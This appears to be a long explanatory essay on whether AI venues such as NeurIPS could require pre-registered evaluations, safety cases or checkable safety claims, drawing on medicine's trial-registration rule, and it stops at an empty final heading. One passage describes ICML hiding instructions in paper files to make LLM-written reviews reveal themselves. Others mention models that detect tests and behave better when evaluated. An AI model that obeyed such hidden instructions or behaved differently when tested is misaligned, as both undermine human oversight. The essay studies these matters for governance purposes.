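# Could journals and conferences enforce safety conditions on frontier AI research?

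## What a safety condition on publication would be

A safety condition on publication is a requirement that researchers do or show something about the safety of their work before a journal or conference will accept it. Medicine has had a comparable rule since 2005, when leading journals began to refuse clinical trials that had not been registered in advance. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, noted that AI venues do not require researchers to register any experiment beforehand, let alone a safety test. Proposals to change this mostly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A journal or conference can attach conditions only to work that passes through it, so the prospects of any such rule depend first on how AI research reaches its readers.

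### How AI research becomes public

There are four main routes to publication, and a single piece of work often takes more than one. A company can publish its findings itself, choosing what to include, in a blog post, a technical report or a system card (a developer's own account of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards). In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) complain that such documents typically give scores, summaries or selected examples, but too little detail for an outsider to rerun the test. The problem extends beyond company reports. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 published test results from 30 organisations. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score was missing in 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, test and metric.

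Authors can also post a preprint, a paper that goes online without peer review, usually on the server arXiv. The remaining routes are conferences and journals, together called venues, which select papers by peer review. A journal takes submissions all year. An AI conference sets a deadline, has experts review the submissions over the following months, and publishes the accepted papers in one batch.

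Conferences play the role in AI that journals play in most other sciences, which *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) attributes to the speed of the field. The three most influential are NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. NeurIPS's main track received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, when it accepted 5,290, or about a quarter, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML received 26,600 submissions in 2026, which *Rejoinder* (2026), a paper on peer review, gives as the largest number in the field's history. AI does have journals, but some of their authors also use the conferences to reach an audience. NeurIPS (2026) announced a track to give 88 papers from three journals "increased visibility". A safety condition that only AI journals adopted would therefore miss most of the important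 work.

At NeurIPS, a few reviewers score each paper, an area chair weighs their reviews and recommends a decision, a senior area chair checks that recommendation against others, and the program chairs settle the hard cases. The main track in 2025 needed 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that their judgement "largely determines our program". Ethics reviewers, of whom NeurIPS (2025) counted 641, take a second look at papers flagged for possible harm. Under the main track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), they advise but cannot reject a paper, though the program chairs can do so on ethical grounds in extreme cases. A safety condition would have to be simple enough for these people to apply, or the venue would need to bring in specialists.

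A venue can give a paper standing in the field, but it doesn't control whether the public can read it. NeurIPS allows authors to post a preprint before or during review, and the preprint stays online if the paper is rejected.

### Three candidate conditions

Suppose a team at an AI company finds a new way to train a large language model to stay on task for many hours. The team trains a model this way and writes a paper reporting that the model completes more programming jobs than its predecessor. The model's written reasoning has also become harder for people to follow. Nobody on the team was trying to build anything dangerous, and the company has not decided whether to release the model.

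One possible condition is that testers pre-register an evaluation by making a dated record of its method, threshold and planned analysis before they run it. This makes it harder to adjust the test until it gives the result they want, which is tempting when another run costs pennies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes a simulation that tested whether language models, like people, let an arbitrary number sway their estimates. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the results ranged from a strong effect in the expected direction to a strong effect in the opposite direction.

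To meet this condition, the imaginary team would first choose a danger to test for and then set a capability threshold, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as a level of ability that makes severe harm possible. Testers can rarely measure the harm itself, so they use stand-in tasks. The team might choose 50 hacking exercises and declare in advance that a model exceeds the threshold if it solves more than ten. It would file the exact model version, the prompts word for word, the sampling settings, the limits on retries and the rule for reading the result. Vaccaro's template includes all of these and a history of any pilot runs. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, set out a similar procedure that ends with a report on every departure from the plan. Neither scheme was designed mainly for this use. Vaccaro writes about behavioural experiments,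 and Carro and colleagues think their protocol is most valuable to small and medium-sized teams. A venue would also have to decide whether the model must pass the test or whether the team need only run it and report the result. The medical rule is of the milder kind, since a registered trial can be published even if it goes badly.

A safety case is a more demanding requirement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a report that gives a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will operate. The practice comes from heavy industry, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal beginning to British nuclear power in 1965. The hacking test would be one piece of evidence in a safety case, and the submitting authors would have to explain why that evidence was enough.

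A safety case is an awkward fit for a paper on a training method, because it concerns a particular system in a particular setting, whereas other people can apply a method to models that its inventors have never seen. The team could make the case only for its own model in its own laboratory. That would still be meaningful, and the definition used by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expressly covers a "training or deployment context". The team would have to say what the model could reach over the network while it trained, who was able to copy it, and what they would have done if its hacking scores had jumped halfway through. Feakins and colleagues would want the team to start earlier. They criticise existing work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. In one of their examples, which is very close to the imaginary paper, managers might consider, before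 development begins, the risk that a new design will perform better but reason less legibly.

The third candidate, disclosure, requires no new test. Authors state what safety evidence they have and let somebody examine it. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose requiring this only of papers that claim a model is below a danger threshold, adequately safeguarded or fit for release. Authors would list each such claim, say exactly which system they tested and under what conditions, and supply the prompts and scoring rules. If publishing that material would be dangerous, they could show it to vetted reviewers in confidence. Authors who could not do that either would have to weaken the claim.

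Under this version, the imaginary team has no obligations if its paper reports only programming scores. Adding a sentence saying that the model remains safe to release, or reporting any result from the hacking test, would trigger the whole procedure. This leaves a gap, because a team can avoid the duty by not testing or by not reporting the tests it ran. A broader rule could close part of the gap by requiring every paper on a frontier model to state which safety tests the authors carried out, with "none" as a permitted answer. Most teams could comply by adding a few lines.

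Timing matters as much as workload. A team can write a disclosure statement the night before the deadline, but it has to pre-register a test before running it, and a safety case of the kind that Feakins and colleagues want has to begin before training. Researchers would need to know about either of the last two conditions while they were still planning the work, perhaps before they had picked a venue.

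### Dangerous results and unsafe work

The three conditions above mainly address whether researchers did the work safely and tested what they made. Whether a result is too dangerous to publish, because readers could use it to do harm, is a separate question. People often conflate the two when they argue about publishing AI research.

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics already separates harms from the research process from the harmful consequences of research once it is public. Under consequences, authors must consider whether others could use their technology to injure people or open security holes, and the conference refuses work whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. The section on process covers fair pay and ethical approval for human participants, and privacy, consent and copyright in data, but not how to contain or test a powerful model during research. The code also asks authors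 to put safeguards on high-risk models when they release them, which is after the research is over.

A paper can fail on either count alone. Its training method might be a few harmless lines of algebra, but the team might have run an untested model with open access to the internet. Another team might study how models help people make pathogens, under tight security and with every test registered, and still produce a paper that should not be published.

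The remedies differ too. If the text is dangerous, withholding it prevents at least some of the harm, and cutting a passage may be enough. But if the work itself was dangerous, the harm or near miss has already happened by the time a paper arrives, and rejecting the paper can't undo it. A condition on conduct can therefore only work in advance, by leading researchers who expect rejection to change their plans. The two questions overlap because evidence of safe conduct may itself be hazardous to publish. A full set of prompts for testing whether a model can help build a weapon, for example, should not go in an appendix, which is why proposals for disclosure tend to include a confidential route.

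### What enforcement requires

A safety condition works only if authors expect the venue to enforce it, so announcing one achieves little by itself. The rule must be clear enough to show what counts as a breach, the venue needs some way to detect breaches and a sanction for them, and authors must care about the sanction.

ICML combined all four in 2026, but for a rule about peer review rather than safety. Some of its reviewers had agreed not to use language models in their reviews. The organisers hid instructions in each paper's file telling any language model that read it to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caught 506 reviewers. Many of them had submitted papers themselves, and ICML rejected 497 papers without completing peer review. The organisers acknowledged that the check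 was easy to evade and probably caught only the most careless reviewers.

The position-paper track at NeurIPS found it harder to enforce its rule that people, not AI systems, must substantially write the papers. Authors had to declare how they had used AI. After running the submissions through detection software, NeurIPS (2026) desk-rejected 178 of them (18.4 per cent) and said it would desk-reject another 123 unless their authors produced evidence of their own work. The chairs concluded that they could not rely on declarations, and that authors should bear the burden of proof and keep records of how they wrote.

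In both cases the organisers already had the text that contained the evidence of the breach. A breach of a safety condition would happen on a developer's own computers, and the paper might show no sign of it. Vaccaro makes the same point about abandoned prompts and unreported models, which leave no trace in the published article. A registry's date stamp proves when a team filed its plan, but not that the team hadn't already run the test. Of the four requirements, detection looks the hardest to meet.

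Sanctions are more readily available. For breaches of its ethics code, NeurIPS can reject a paper or later revoke its publication, give the authors' names to other conferences, inform their employers, and bar them from future meetings. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compared authors whose papers ICLR accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points, with the largest effect among students and postdoctoral researchers. This is decent evidence that rejection hurts early-career researchers. It is much weaker evidence that rejection hurts a company that already employs such people and has a model to sell, and it is the company that decides how to train and test the model.

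### Where opinion divides

There are three positions. The first follows medicine, and would have venues refuse frontier research that lacks a pre-registered evaluation or a safety case. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams already argue for mandatory pre-registration across AI research, though they grant that venues and reviewers would have to agree to it. Vishwarupe and colleagues hold the second position, that venues should check only the safety claims papers make and not regulate how research is conducted. The third is that journals and conferences are the wrong bodies to enforce safety conditions. The choice among these positions depends on five questions: whether authors obey conditions of publication, whether frontier developers need to publish in these venues at all, whether preprints would let authors bypass the rule, whether anyone can check the safety evidence, and whether rival venues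 would adopt a common rule and keep to it.

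## The case for copying medicine's trial registration rule

The best argument for a registration rule in AI is that medical editors once got results where a law had fallen short. Since 1997, US law had required drug companies to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions. Turner (2004), in *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database*, cites a study which found that only 48 per cent of 127 company cancer trials that belonged in the official registry were there. Editors of eleven journals then announced that they would refuse unregistered trials, and the registry grew by 73 per cent in the five months around their deadlines. The editors could not fine or inspect anybody, but they could reject papers, as AI conferences can.

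### How the medical rule came about

The editors wanted to stop companies and researchers from publishing only the trials that went well. *Publication bias* (Simes, 1986) had shown that conclusions about treatments for ovarian cancer changed depending on whether the analysis included unpublished trials. Simes proposed an international registry of all clinical trials. If every trial enters a public list before anyone knows its results, a company can still withhold a bad result, but other people can see that the results are missing.

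The proposal took almost two decades to become a rule. Hundreds of registries existed by 2004, but they were often voluntary and uncoordinated. Two scandals over hidden results followed. *Registering transparency* (Fernández-González, 2023) describes a trial of GlaxoSmithKline's antidepressant Paxil in adolescents between 1994 and 1998. An internal memo called it "commercially unacceptable" to state that the trial had not demonstrated efficacy. The 2001 article on the trial concluded that the drug was effective and well tolerated, though one of its tables included data on suicidal risk. New York's attorney general sued the company for fraud in June 2004. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx the same year. Researchers had linked the drug to heart attacks as early as 2000, but the main trial publication left out the findings on cardiovascular safety, according to *Registration of published randomized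 trials*.

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members included *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published a joint editorial in all its journals. *Clinical trial registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2004) required authors to register trials by the start of enrolment if enrolment began after 1 July 2005. Authors had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way. They had to enter basic facts, such as the treatment, the hypothesis, the main outcome, the planned number of patients and the source of funding. They did not have to show that the treatment worked or was safe.

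The editors had overlooked that many researchers could not use the only registry that met their criteria, ClinicalTrials.gov, run by the US National Library of Medicine. It accepted only trials sponsored by the US government, or multi-site trials that included locations outside the United States and were sponsored by companies applying for US approval. ICMJE's *Update on Trials Registration* (2004) acknowledged the oversight a month later and reported that the library would now register trials from anywhere for free.

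Drug companies also objected that registration would cause delay and reveal their plans to competitors. The editors replied that public confidence would outweigh these drawbacks. But in *Update on Trials Registration*, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005) accepted that compulsory registration of exploratory trials might slow innovation, and left each editor to decide those cases individually for two years. However, they said they would treat a registration as inadequate if it gave "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, as some companies' entries had.

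Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* that the registry grew from 13,153 studies on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October. Trials from universities, foundations and similar bodies, excluding purely observational studies, rose from 273 to 4,825. Company studies that fell outside the 1997 law rose from 77 to 1,348, so legal duty cannot explain that part of the increase. New entries spiked around the editors' deadline of 13 September. Neither the scandals nor the bill before Congress accounts for that spike, though both were also pushing companies to register.

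The quality of the entries varied. Merck cut the share of its records with no specific drug name from 91 per cent to less than 1 per cent, but in October the share was still 21 per cent at GlaxoSmithKline and 11 per cent at Pfizer. Zarin and colleagues also examined 657 descriptions of a trial's main outcome from the ten largest drug companies and found that only 31 per cent gave both a specific measure and a time for taking it. The September deadline applied to trials already under way, so the spike doesn't show that researchers had begun to register trials in advance.

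Still, registration spread quickly. By 2007 the registry held 36,249 trials from about 140 countries (Zarin, Ide and colleagues, 2007, *Issues in the registration of clinical trials*). Van der Weyden (2007) wrote in *The ICMJE and URM* that the member journals rarely received unregistered trials any more, though this was an insider's account based on conversations with other editors. In the same year Congress widened the legal duty to register and required sponsors of certain trials to post summary results, which the journals do not require (ICMJE, *Clinical Trials Registration*).

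### Why refusing papers was enough

A company planning a trial does not know whether the trial will succeed. If it does, the company will want to publish in a leading journal, so it has to register the trial at the start to keep that option open. If the trial fails, the registry entry is already public. The rule can therefore affect even trials that nobody submits to a journal.

A rule like medicine's is attractive for frontier AI. Suppose the leading conferences accepted papers on a frontier model only if the developer had registered its safety tests beforehand. A developer that might want to publish would have to register before it knew the scores. If the model then did alarmingly well on a hacking test and the developer left out the result, the omission would be conspicuous. But the incentive to register trials depended on several features of medicine in 2005, and AI has only some of them.

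Medicine already had a public registry, although the library had to open it up. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, finds no standard equivalent in AI. Building one should be fairly easy, since a registry is mostly a searchable database with reliable dates. Deciding what to make public is harder. ICMJE's *Clinical Trials* rejects any registration that the public cannot see, including entries for medical devices that US law lets companies keep private until approval. But a detailed plan for testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen should probably stay private. An AI registry could publish the date and title of such a plan and seal the rest, but then outsiders could not tell whether the plan was precise or as vague as a drug trial entry that names the treatment only as "investigational drug".

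The editors also had a natural unit to register. A clinical trial assigns people to treatments to compare the effects on their health, and it counts as one trial even if forty hospitals take part. An AI registry could list models, training runs, tests or papers, but these don't correspond one to one. Dozens of papers may study the same model, a single paper may compare dozens of models, and a developer may alter a model every few weeks without changing its name. The most workable unit is probably one test on one exact version of a model. The definition doesn't have to be perfect at first, though. In 2005 ICMJE narrowed its definition of a trial to studies with a comparison group, and in 2007 it adopted a broader one.

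A journal editor could check compliance in a few minutes, with no expertise in the disease, by looking up a trial's registration number and comparing the date with the start of enrolment. A conference could do the same for a pre-registered evaluation, but not for a safety case, because somebody has to read the argument and judge whether the evidence supports it. The medical precedent therefore supports pre-registered evaluations much better than safety cases, even though people who favour strict conditions often want both. Even for evaluations, a registration date is weaker evidence than it is in medicine, because there are no hospitals, ethics committees or patients to confirm when the testing began.

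A small number of medical journals could set the terms for trial registration. Van der Weyden describes ICMJE as a committee with no constitution, no chair and no jurisdiction over other journals. It grew out of an effort to standardise the format of manuscripts. Three conferences dominate AI, so a common rule there would need fewer signatures than the eleven behind the medical rule in 2004. However, the medical editors had been meeting since 1978, and in 2001 they had already published a joint policy on company control of research.

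Finally, drug companies wanted to publish in journals. Published trials influence doctors, insurers and the experts who write treatment guidelines, so a paper in *The Lancet* could help sell a drug. An AI company can let customers try its product instead, which makes this the weakest part of the comparison. If frontier developers do not need conference papers, they have no incentive to register, however well the rest of the scheme works.

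### What registration would add to a safety test

Medicine guards against dangerous experiments mainly through ethics committees, which review a trial before it starts, and regulators, which decide whether a drug may go on sale. Registration is a separate requirement, and ICMJE states that ethical approval does not count as registration. When the editors added this public record, others already had the power to stop a trial or keep a drug off the market. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* lists independent ethics and safety committees as "not a standard" in AI. If AI copied only the registry, a developer could record a reckless experiment in advance, carry it out as planned and publish the results.

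The case for registration is therefore that it would produce honest evidence about safety, which is still worth having. Researchers who register a trial state how many patients they plan to enrol. Testers using an AI registry would state how many attempts they plan to make, which would show how little some tests can establish. According to the physician's comparison, a typical misuse test involves three to ten experts trying to get dangerous help out of a model. Even if ten independent teams tried and all failed, the test could not rule out, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, that one team in four would succeed. If each team has a probability *p* of success, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 26 per cent.

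To rule out a success rate above one in 1,000, about 3,000 teams would have to try and fail. That would cost $3 billion if each team had a budget of $1 million, and hardly any developer would pay that much. Registration wouldn't require developers to run a test that large, but it would require them to declare the test's size in advance. Readers could then judge how strong the evidence was behind a statement like "we found no dangerous capability".

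### Finding the equivalent of the first patient

The medical rule sets its deadline at the enrolment of the first patient. At that point nobody knows the results, the treatment has not yet harmed anyone in the trial, and people outside the company can confirm the date. In AI development, the candidates for such a deadline are the start of training, the start of testing and release, but none of them has all three properties.

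The imaginary team described earlier has a new training method that keeps a model on task for many hours. If the team had to register before training, it would file its hacking test and threshold before the model existed. Registering this early would cover the most, including accidents during training, risky use of the model inside the company, and models that the company trains and then quietly shelves. The team would also have to choose its threshold without knowing how the model would score.

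But a developer that registered before training would have little idea what the model could do, and might register a hacking test for a model whose main danger was something else. It could not name the exact version to test because that version would not exist yet. Researchers who study another organisation's model would depend on that organisation having registered. Developers would object, as GlaxoSmithKline did in 2006, that early disclosure lets rivals copy their ideas, and announcing a planned training run could reveal a good deal. The rule would also need a size threshold to exempt students who train small models on a university computer. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* mentions 10²⁶ computing operations as an example of the thresholds that regulators have considered.

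Registration before testing fits the original purpose of the medical rule better. The team could specify the version, the prompts and the analysis because its model would be finished. It could no longer secretly move the threshold after seeing the score, or secretly run six tests and report only the best two. Outside researchers could comply as easily as developers. But this rule would miss problems during training and do nothing about a model that staff had already been using for weeks.

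Registration would also be vulnerable to rehearsal, where a team runs a test secretly before deciding whether to register it. According to the physician's comparison, a late-stage (phase 3) drug trial takes 3.8 years on average and costs about $20 million, so a company is unlikely to rehearse one. But the imaginary team could put its model through 50 hacking exercises in an afternoon, look at the score, and register the test the next morning. A venue could ask authors to declare all earlier runs, so that hiding a rehearsal would at least require a false statement. An independent tester who kept the exercises from the developer would be a stronger safeguard, but would take more time and money.

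The date of release is the easiest to verify, because customers can see when a product appears. A rule tied to release would catch companies that put a model on sale without planning any safety tests. But by then the developer may have months of results, and registration would no longer prevent it from choosing which to report. ICMJE says that registering a trial when the manuscript is ready "meets none of these purposes". A company that kept its model internal would also never reach the deadline. The imaginary team had not decided whether to release its model, so it could submit its paper without registering anything.

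For a conference, the start of testing looks like the best time to require registration. By then authors can write a precise plan, and it is still early enough to limit selective reporting. Venues also worried about training could ask for a brief notice before the largest training runs and for the details of the tests later.

Journals and conferences should not copy ICMJE's 2004 wording too closely. It exempted studies designed to detect major toxicity, the closest medical equivalent to tests for dangerous capabilities. ICMJE's broader definition, which applies to trials that began enrolling in or after July 2008, includes adverse events among the outcomes that make a study a trial.

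### Who has carried the idea into AI

The smallest step is to apply medicine's registration rule to medical trials of AI, and *NEJM AI*, a sister journal of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, has taken it. Jeffrey Drazen and Charlotte Haug set out the journal's rule in their editorial *Trials of AI Interventions Must Be Preregistered* (2024), which covers trials that start after 1 January 2025. Both had signed the ICMJE statement of 2004. Haug had already argued, in NEJM Group's *NEJM AI to Educate Clinicians About Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medicine*, that AI tools should meet the same standard of evidence as other clinical interventions. *Generative AI intervention clinical trials* (2024), a letter to a surgical journal by Wu, Sun and colleagues, also called for pre-registration.

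The *NEJM AI* rule is good evidence that editors see no reason to exempt software from registration. It is much weaker evidence for extending registration to frontier models, because a hospital trial of an AI tool is still a clinical trial, with real patients, a start date and existing registries that will accept it. For frontier model research, someone would have to decide what corresponds to enrolling the first patient.

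*Charting a new course in healthcare* departs further from trial registration. It proposes a registry for medical algorithms in early development, because existing databases have no fields for the information that matters at that stage. Developers would describe how they collected the training data, what the data contain, how the model is specified and what its users will see, but they would not have to share code. A frontier developer might accept that compromise, but would probably resist describing its training data in such detail.

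Hill makes the broadest proposal in *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*, which calls for an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov". Organisations would register each new AI product or major update, and assess its psychological, ethical and societal effects before release. Hill does not expect these assessments to be as slow or expensive as drug trials, and would allow small pilots and simulations. High-risk systems would have to meet thresholds for safety and trust before deployment.

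Despite its name, Hill's scheme is more like drug approval than like ClinicalTrials.gov, where a registration remains valid even if the trial fails completely. The scheme needs an authority that can keep a product off the market. A conference could require authors to use such a registry and reject a paper if its model missed the threshold, but the company could still sell the model.

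## The case for checking only the safety claims that papers make

A conference could refuse to publish safety claims that nobody can check, without regulating how research is done. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to do this. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed mechanisms to support verifiable claims about AI.

Vishwarupe and colleagues complain of an "evidential inversion". Researchers in most of machine learning expect more evidence for a bigger claim. A paper that reports a score on a standard image-recognition test usually comes with its code, so other people can run the test. But a statement that outside experts got no dangerous help from a model may come with no protocol, even though governments and customers might rely on the statement.

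Audits of published AI documentation support this. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 public claims by 12 model developers and could directly verify only 21 per cent from the information released with them. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete test descriptions and lack of access to the test setting. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 38.1 per cent of 412 claims in model cards and benchmark reports as well supported, compared with 26.3 per cent of the safety claims.

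Most of those documents are never submitted to a conference, so a conference rule would not reach them. The evidence on research papers is thinner. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave acceptably. None cited an independent replication, an audit or an outside attempt to break its central result, and only one met the standard for disclosure. Navaie coded the papers alone and calls the results indicative. With so few papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent.

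NeurIPS has begun to encourage checks after publication. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* announced that an existing reproducibility challenge would become an official track in 2026, as an experiment, and its *MLRC 2026* invited papers that test specific claims from published work. But nobody can rerun a test whose prompts and scoring rules are secret. Vishwarupe and colleagues would require authors to address this secrecy before acceptance.

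### Which claims the rule would cover

The proposal covers claims about highly capable general-purpose models when those claims are likely to inform governments, standards bodies or buyers. A model counts if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, which is the threshold for "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act. The proposal also lists the threshold of 10²⁶ in California's law SB-53, but any model above that already exceeds the EU's.

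The rule covers a paper that meets the size condition only if its authors also use their results to argue that a model is safe enough, that its safeguards are adequate or that it falls on one side of a danger threshold. "Our model refused 94 per cent of harmful prompts" is a description, but it becomes a safety claim when the authors use it in the abstract or conclusion to justify release.

Vishwarupe and colleagues saw two ways around this. A company could train a small but dangerous model that stayed under the compute threshold, or authors could report worrying results without drawing a conclusion from them. They therefore added a trigger that depends only on the paper's text. Regardless of the results, the rule would cover any paper that reports a test of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks on its own, copy itself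 or strategically deceive people.

This trigger is easy to apply but broad. A university group that found a model dangerously deceptive would face the same paperwork as a company that found its own model harmless. That may be justified, since false alarms also do damage, but the main worry behind the proposal is false reassurance.

### What authors would hand over

Every author would state whether the paper makes a frontier safety claim, which should take most of them a few minutes. Those who answered yes would fill in a claim inventory, which might take several hours. For each claim, they would list the materials needed to evaluate it, say who may see those materials, and describe the uncertainties.

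The inventory includes a scope statement, in which authors say which version of the model they tested, whether they tested it offline or in a live product, and which other components, such as automatic graders or human monitors, were in place. They also say what might make the result misleading. For instance, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, similarly recommends comparing what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

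Authors then choose one of three tiers for each claim:

- **Public.** This is the default. Authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules and exact model version, so that others can rerun the test. The claim carries full weight.
- **Controlled.** If publication would create a material risk, vetted experts examine the evidence in confidence and publish a short statement on whether it is adequate. The claim can still be strong, but with qualifications.
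- **Restricted.** If even confidential review is impossible, authors explain why. The claim may then appear only as background. It cannot support a statement that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the principle behind this "right-scaling", which means limiting a claim to what reviewers can see. A paper whose main result rests on a restricted claim would not be suitable for NeurIPS as an empirical safety paper. Reviewers could also challenge the choice of tier, since a company might call ordinary prompts hazardous to avoid releasing them.

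### A paper with one claim in each tier

To show how this would work, Vishwarupe and colleagues invented a paper about a model called Frontier-7B. The paper's title says that training the model to refuse dangerous requests reduces the help it could give a weapon-maker to below a critical threshold. If the name means 7 billion parameters, the model is almost certainly too small to meet the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so the model would have to train on about 240 trillion tokens to reach it. The paper would still fall under the rule because it reports a weapons test.

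The public claim is that the model's refusal rate on a published set of harmful prompts rose from 71 to 94 per cent after the training, an increase of 23 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 19.4 to 26.7). Anyone could rerun this test, so the claim has full support, but only for refusals on those prompts. The example mistakenly states that the training "reduces" the refusal rate, an error any reader can catch from the numbers.

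The central claim is that the model stays below the danger threshold on 2,400 private prompts. The authors give a confidential panel the prompts, the scoring, the reasons for the threshold and access to the model. The panel finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope, but adds three caveats. The automatic grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8 per cent of a sample of 200 prompts, and the authors did not account for that error in their threshold calculation. They also tested the model without the software that lets it act as an agent, and did not check whether it could detect that it was being tested. The results can therefore support the claim that the model was below the threshold in an offline, non-agentic test, but not the same claim about an agent with tools.

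The restricted claim is that incidents did not escalate during 90 days of monitoring in real use. Neither readers nor the panel can see the monitoring data. The paper may mention the result as context but can't use it to justify release.

The example also has a flaw that the panel's caveats don't cover. According to the scope statement, the private test used a version of the model with its refusals relaxed and its other safeguards switched off. This is a sensible way to find out what a model knows, but it can hardly support the title's claim that refusal training made the model safer. A careful reader could notice the mismatch from the scope statement, but a reviewer who only checked that the statement was present and complete would miss it.

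### What a checkable report contains

A rule that authors must supply enough evidence has to define "enough". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) does this for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities with a reporting standard of 28 criteria, and Vishwarupe and colleagues aligned their inventory with it. A report must explain which threat the test concerns, how the testers built and graded it, and how hard they tried to draw out the model's best performance. It must also give the model's scores, compare them with people's scores or explain why it can't, and state the testers' conclusions. STREAM's designers think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to other dangers, such as hacking.

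In one of the standard's sample answers, the testers recorded in advance that a score below 60 per cent would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. They explain that science undergraduates score 60 per cent and that multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would be only minor evidence of danger and would call for more tests. Readers can see each step of this reasoning, even if they disagree with it.

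Small details of a test can change its result. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59 per cent on a virology test, the same as the older o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later asked them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent against 35 for o1. The easier format had probably hidden an improvement. OpenAI did disclose the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended version.

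Reed and colleagues checked three reports against the STREAM standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published them in spring 2025, before the standard existed. At least one report met, in full or in part, 16 of the 23 criteria they counted. None gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or concrete results that would have changed the conclusion. Three reports from one season are weak evidence of current practice, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed. But these were among the most detailed reports of their time, so a conference that demanded every item would have asked for more than any of the three companies then published.

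STREAM covers only how well a test is reported, so a report can meet the standard even if the test is badly flawed. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. The standard is useful because it would give outside experts enough information to find the flaws. If details are too sensitive to publish, it allows a statement from an independent body that has seen them, much as the controlled tier does.

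### Introducing and enforcing the rule

Vishwarupe and colleagues would phase in the rule over three years. In the first year, NeurIPS would add five questions to its author checklist, and ordinary reviewers would check that the answers were present and coherent. In the second year, it would test the confidential panel on at most five papers. In the third year, it would label accepted papers "Publicly Reproducible", "Confidentially Reviewed" or "Restricted Claim", introduce sanctions, and invite ICML and ICLR to adopt the same rule.

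In the first year of the NeurIPS rule, a team that chose controlled disclosure would have no secure system for showing anyone its evidence, so it is unclear how strong a claim it could make. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which deals with the disclosure of training data, advises against requiring unverifiable disclosures unless there is a process to support them. The rule would come close to doing that for sensitive tests that year, though it would still expose claims that omit versions or are vague about scope.

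The sanctions depend on what the authors did. If they justify their choice of tier poorly, they must revise the paper. If they refuse to accept a lower tier, the area chair treats the claim as weaker in the summary, and the paper carries the "Restricted Claim" label. Authors who claim in bad faith that their evidence needs confidential review face desk rejection and, in extreme cases, a referral under the conference's code of conduct. Authors who wrongly say that their paper contains no safety claim face no separate penalty, but reviewers would report the problem to the area chair.

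Vishwarupe and colleagues reply to five objections. One is that the most important tests are too dangerous to publish. They answer that vetted experts can examine them in private, as ethics boards already do with patients' records. Another is that a model may behave differently in use than in any repeatable test. They accept this but say a scope statement at least lets readers trace the uncertainty. Critics might also fear that confidential reviewers would leak material or favour companies they know. The proposal would exclude reviewers with recent ties to the developer, limit reviewers' terms and log their access.

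The remaining two objections are about whether companies would take part. The first is that frontier developers don't need the approval of NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers submit their most significant technical work there because peer review gives it a legitimacy that company reports lack, but they offer no figures for this. The second is that the rule would drive companies away. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that if a company can't show its evidence even in confidence, that is "information about the claim". But reviewers get this information only if the company submits the paper with the claim still in it.

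### A stricter code

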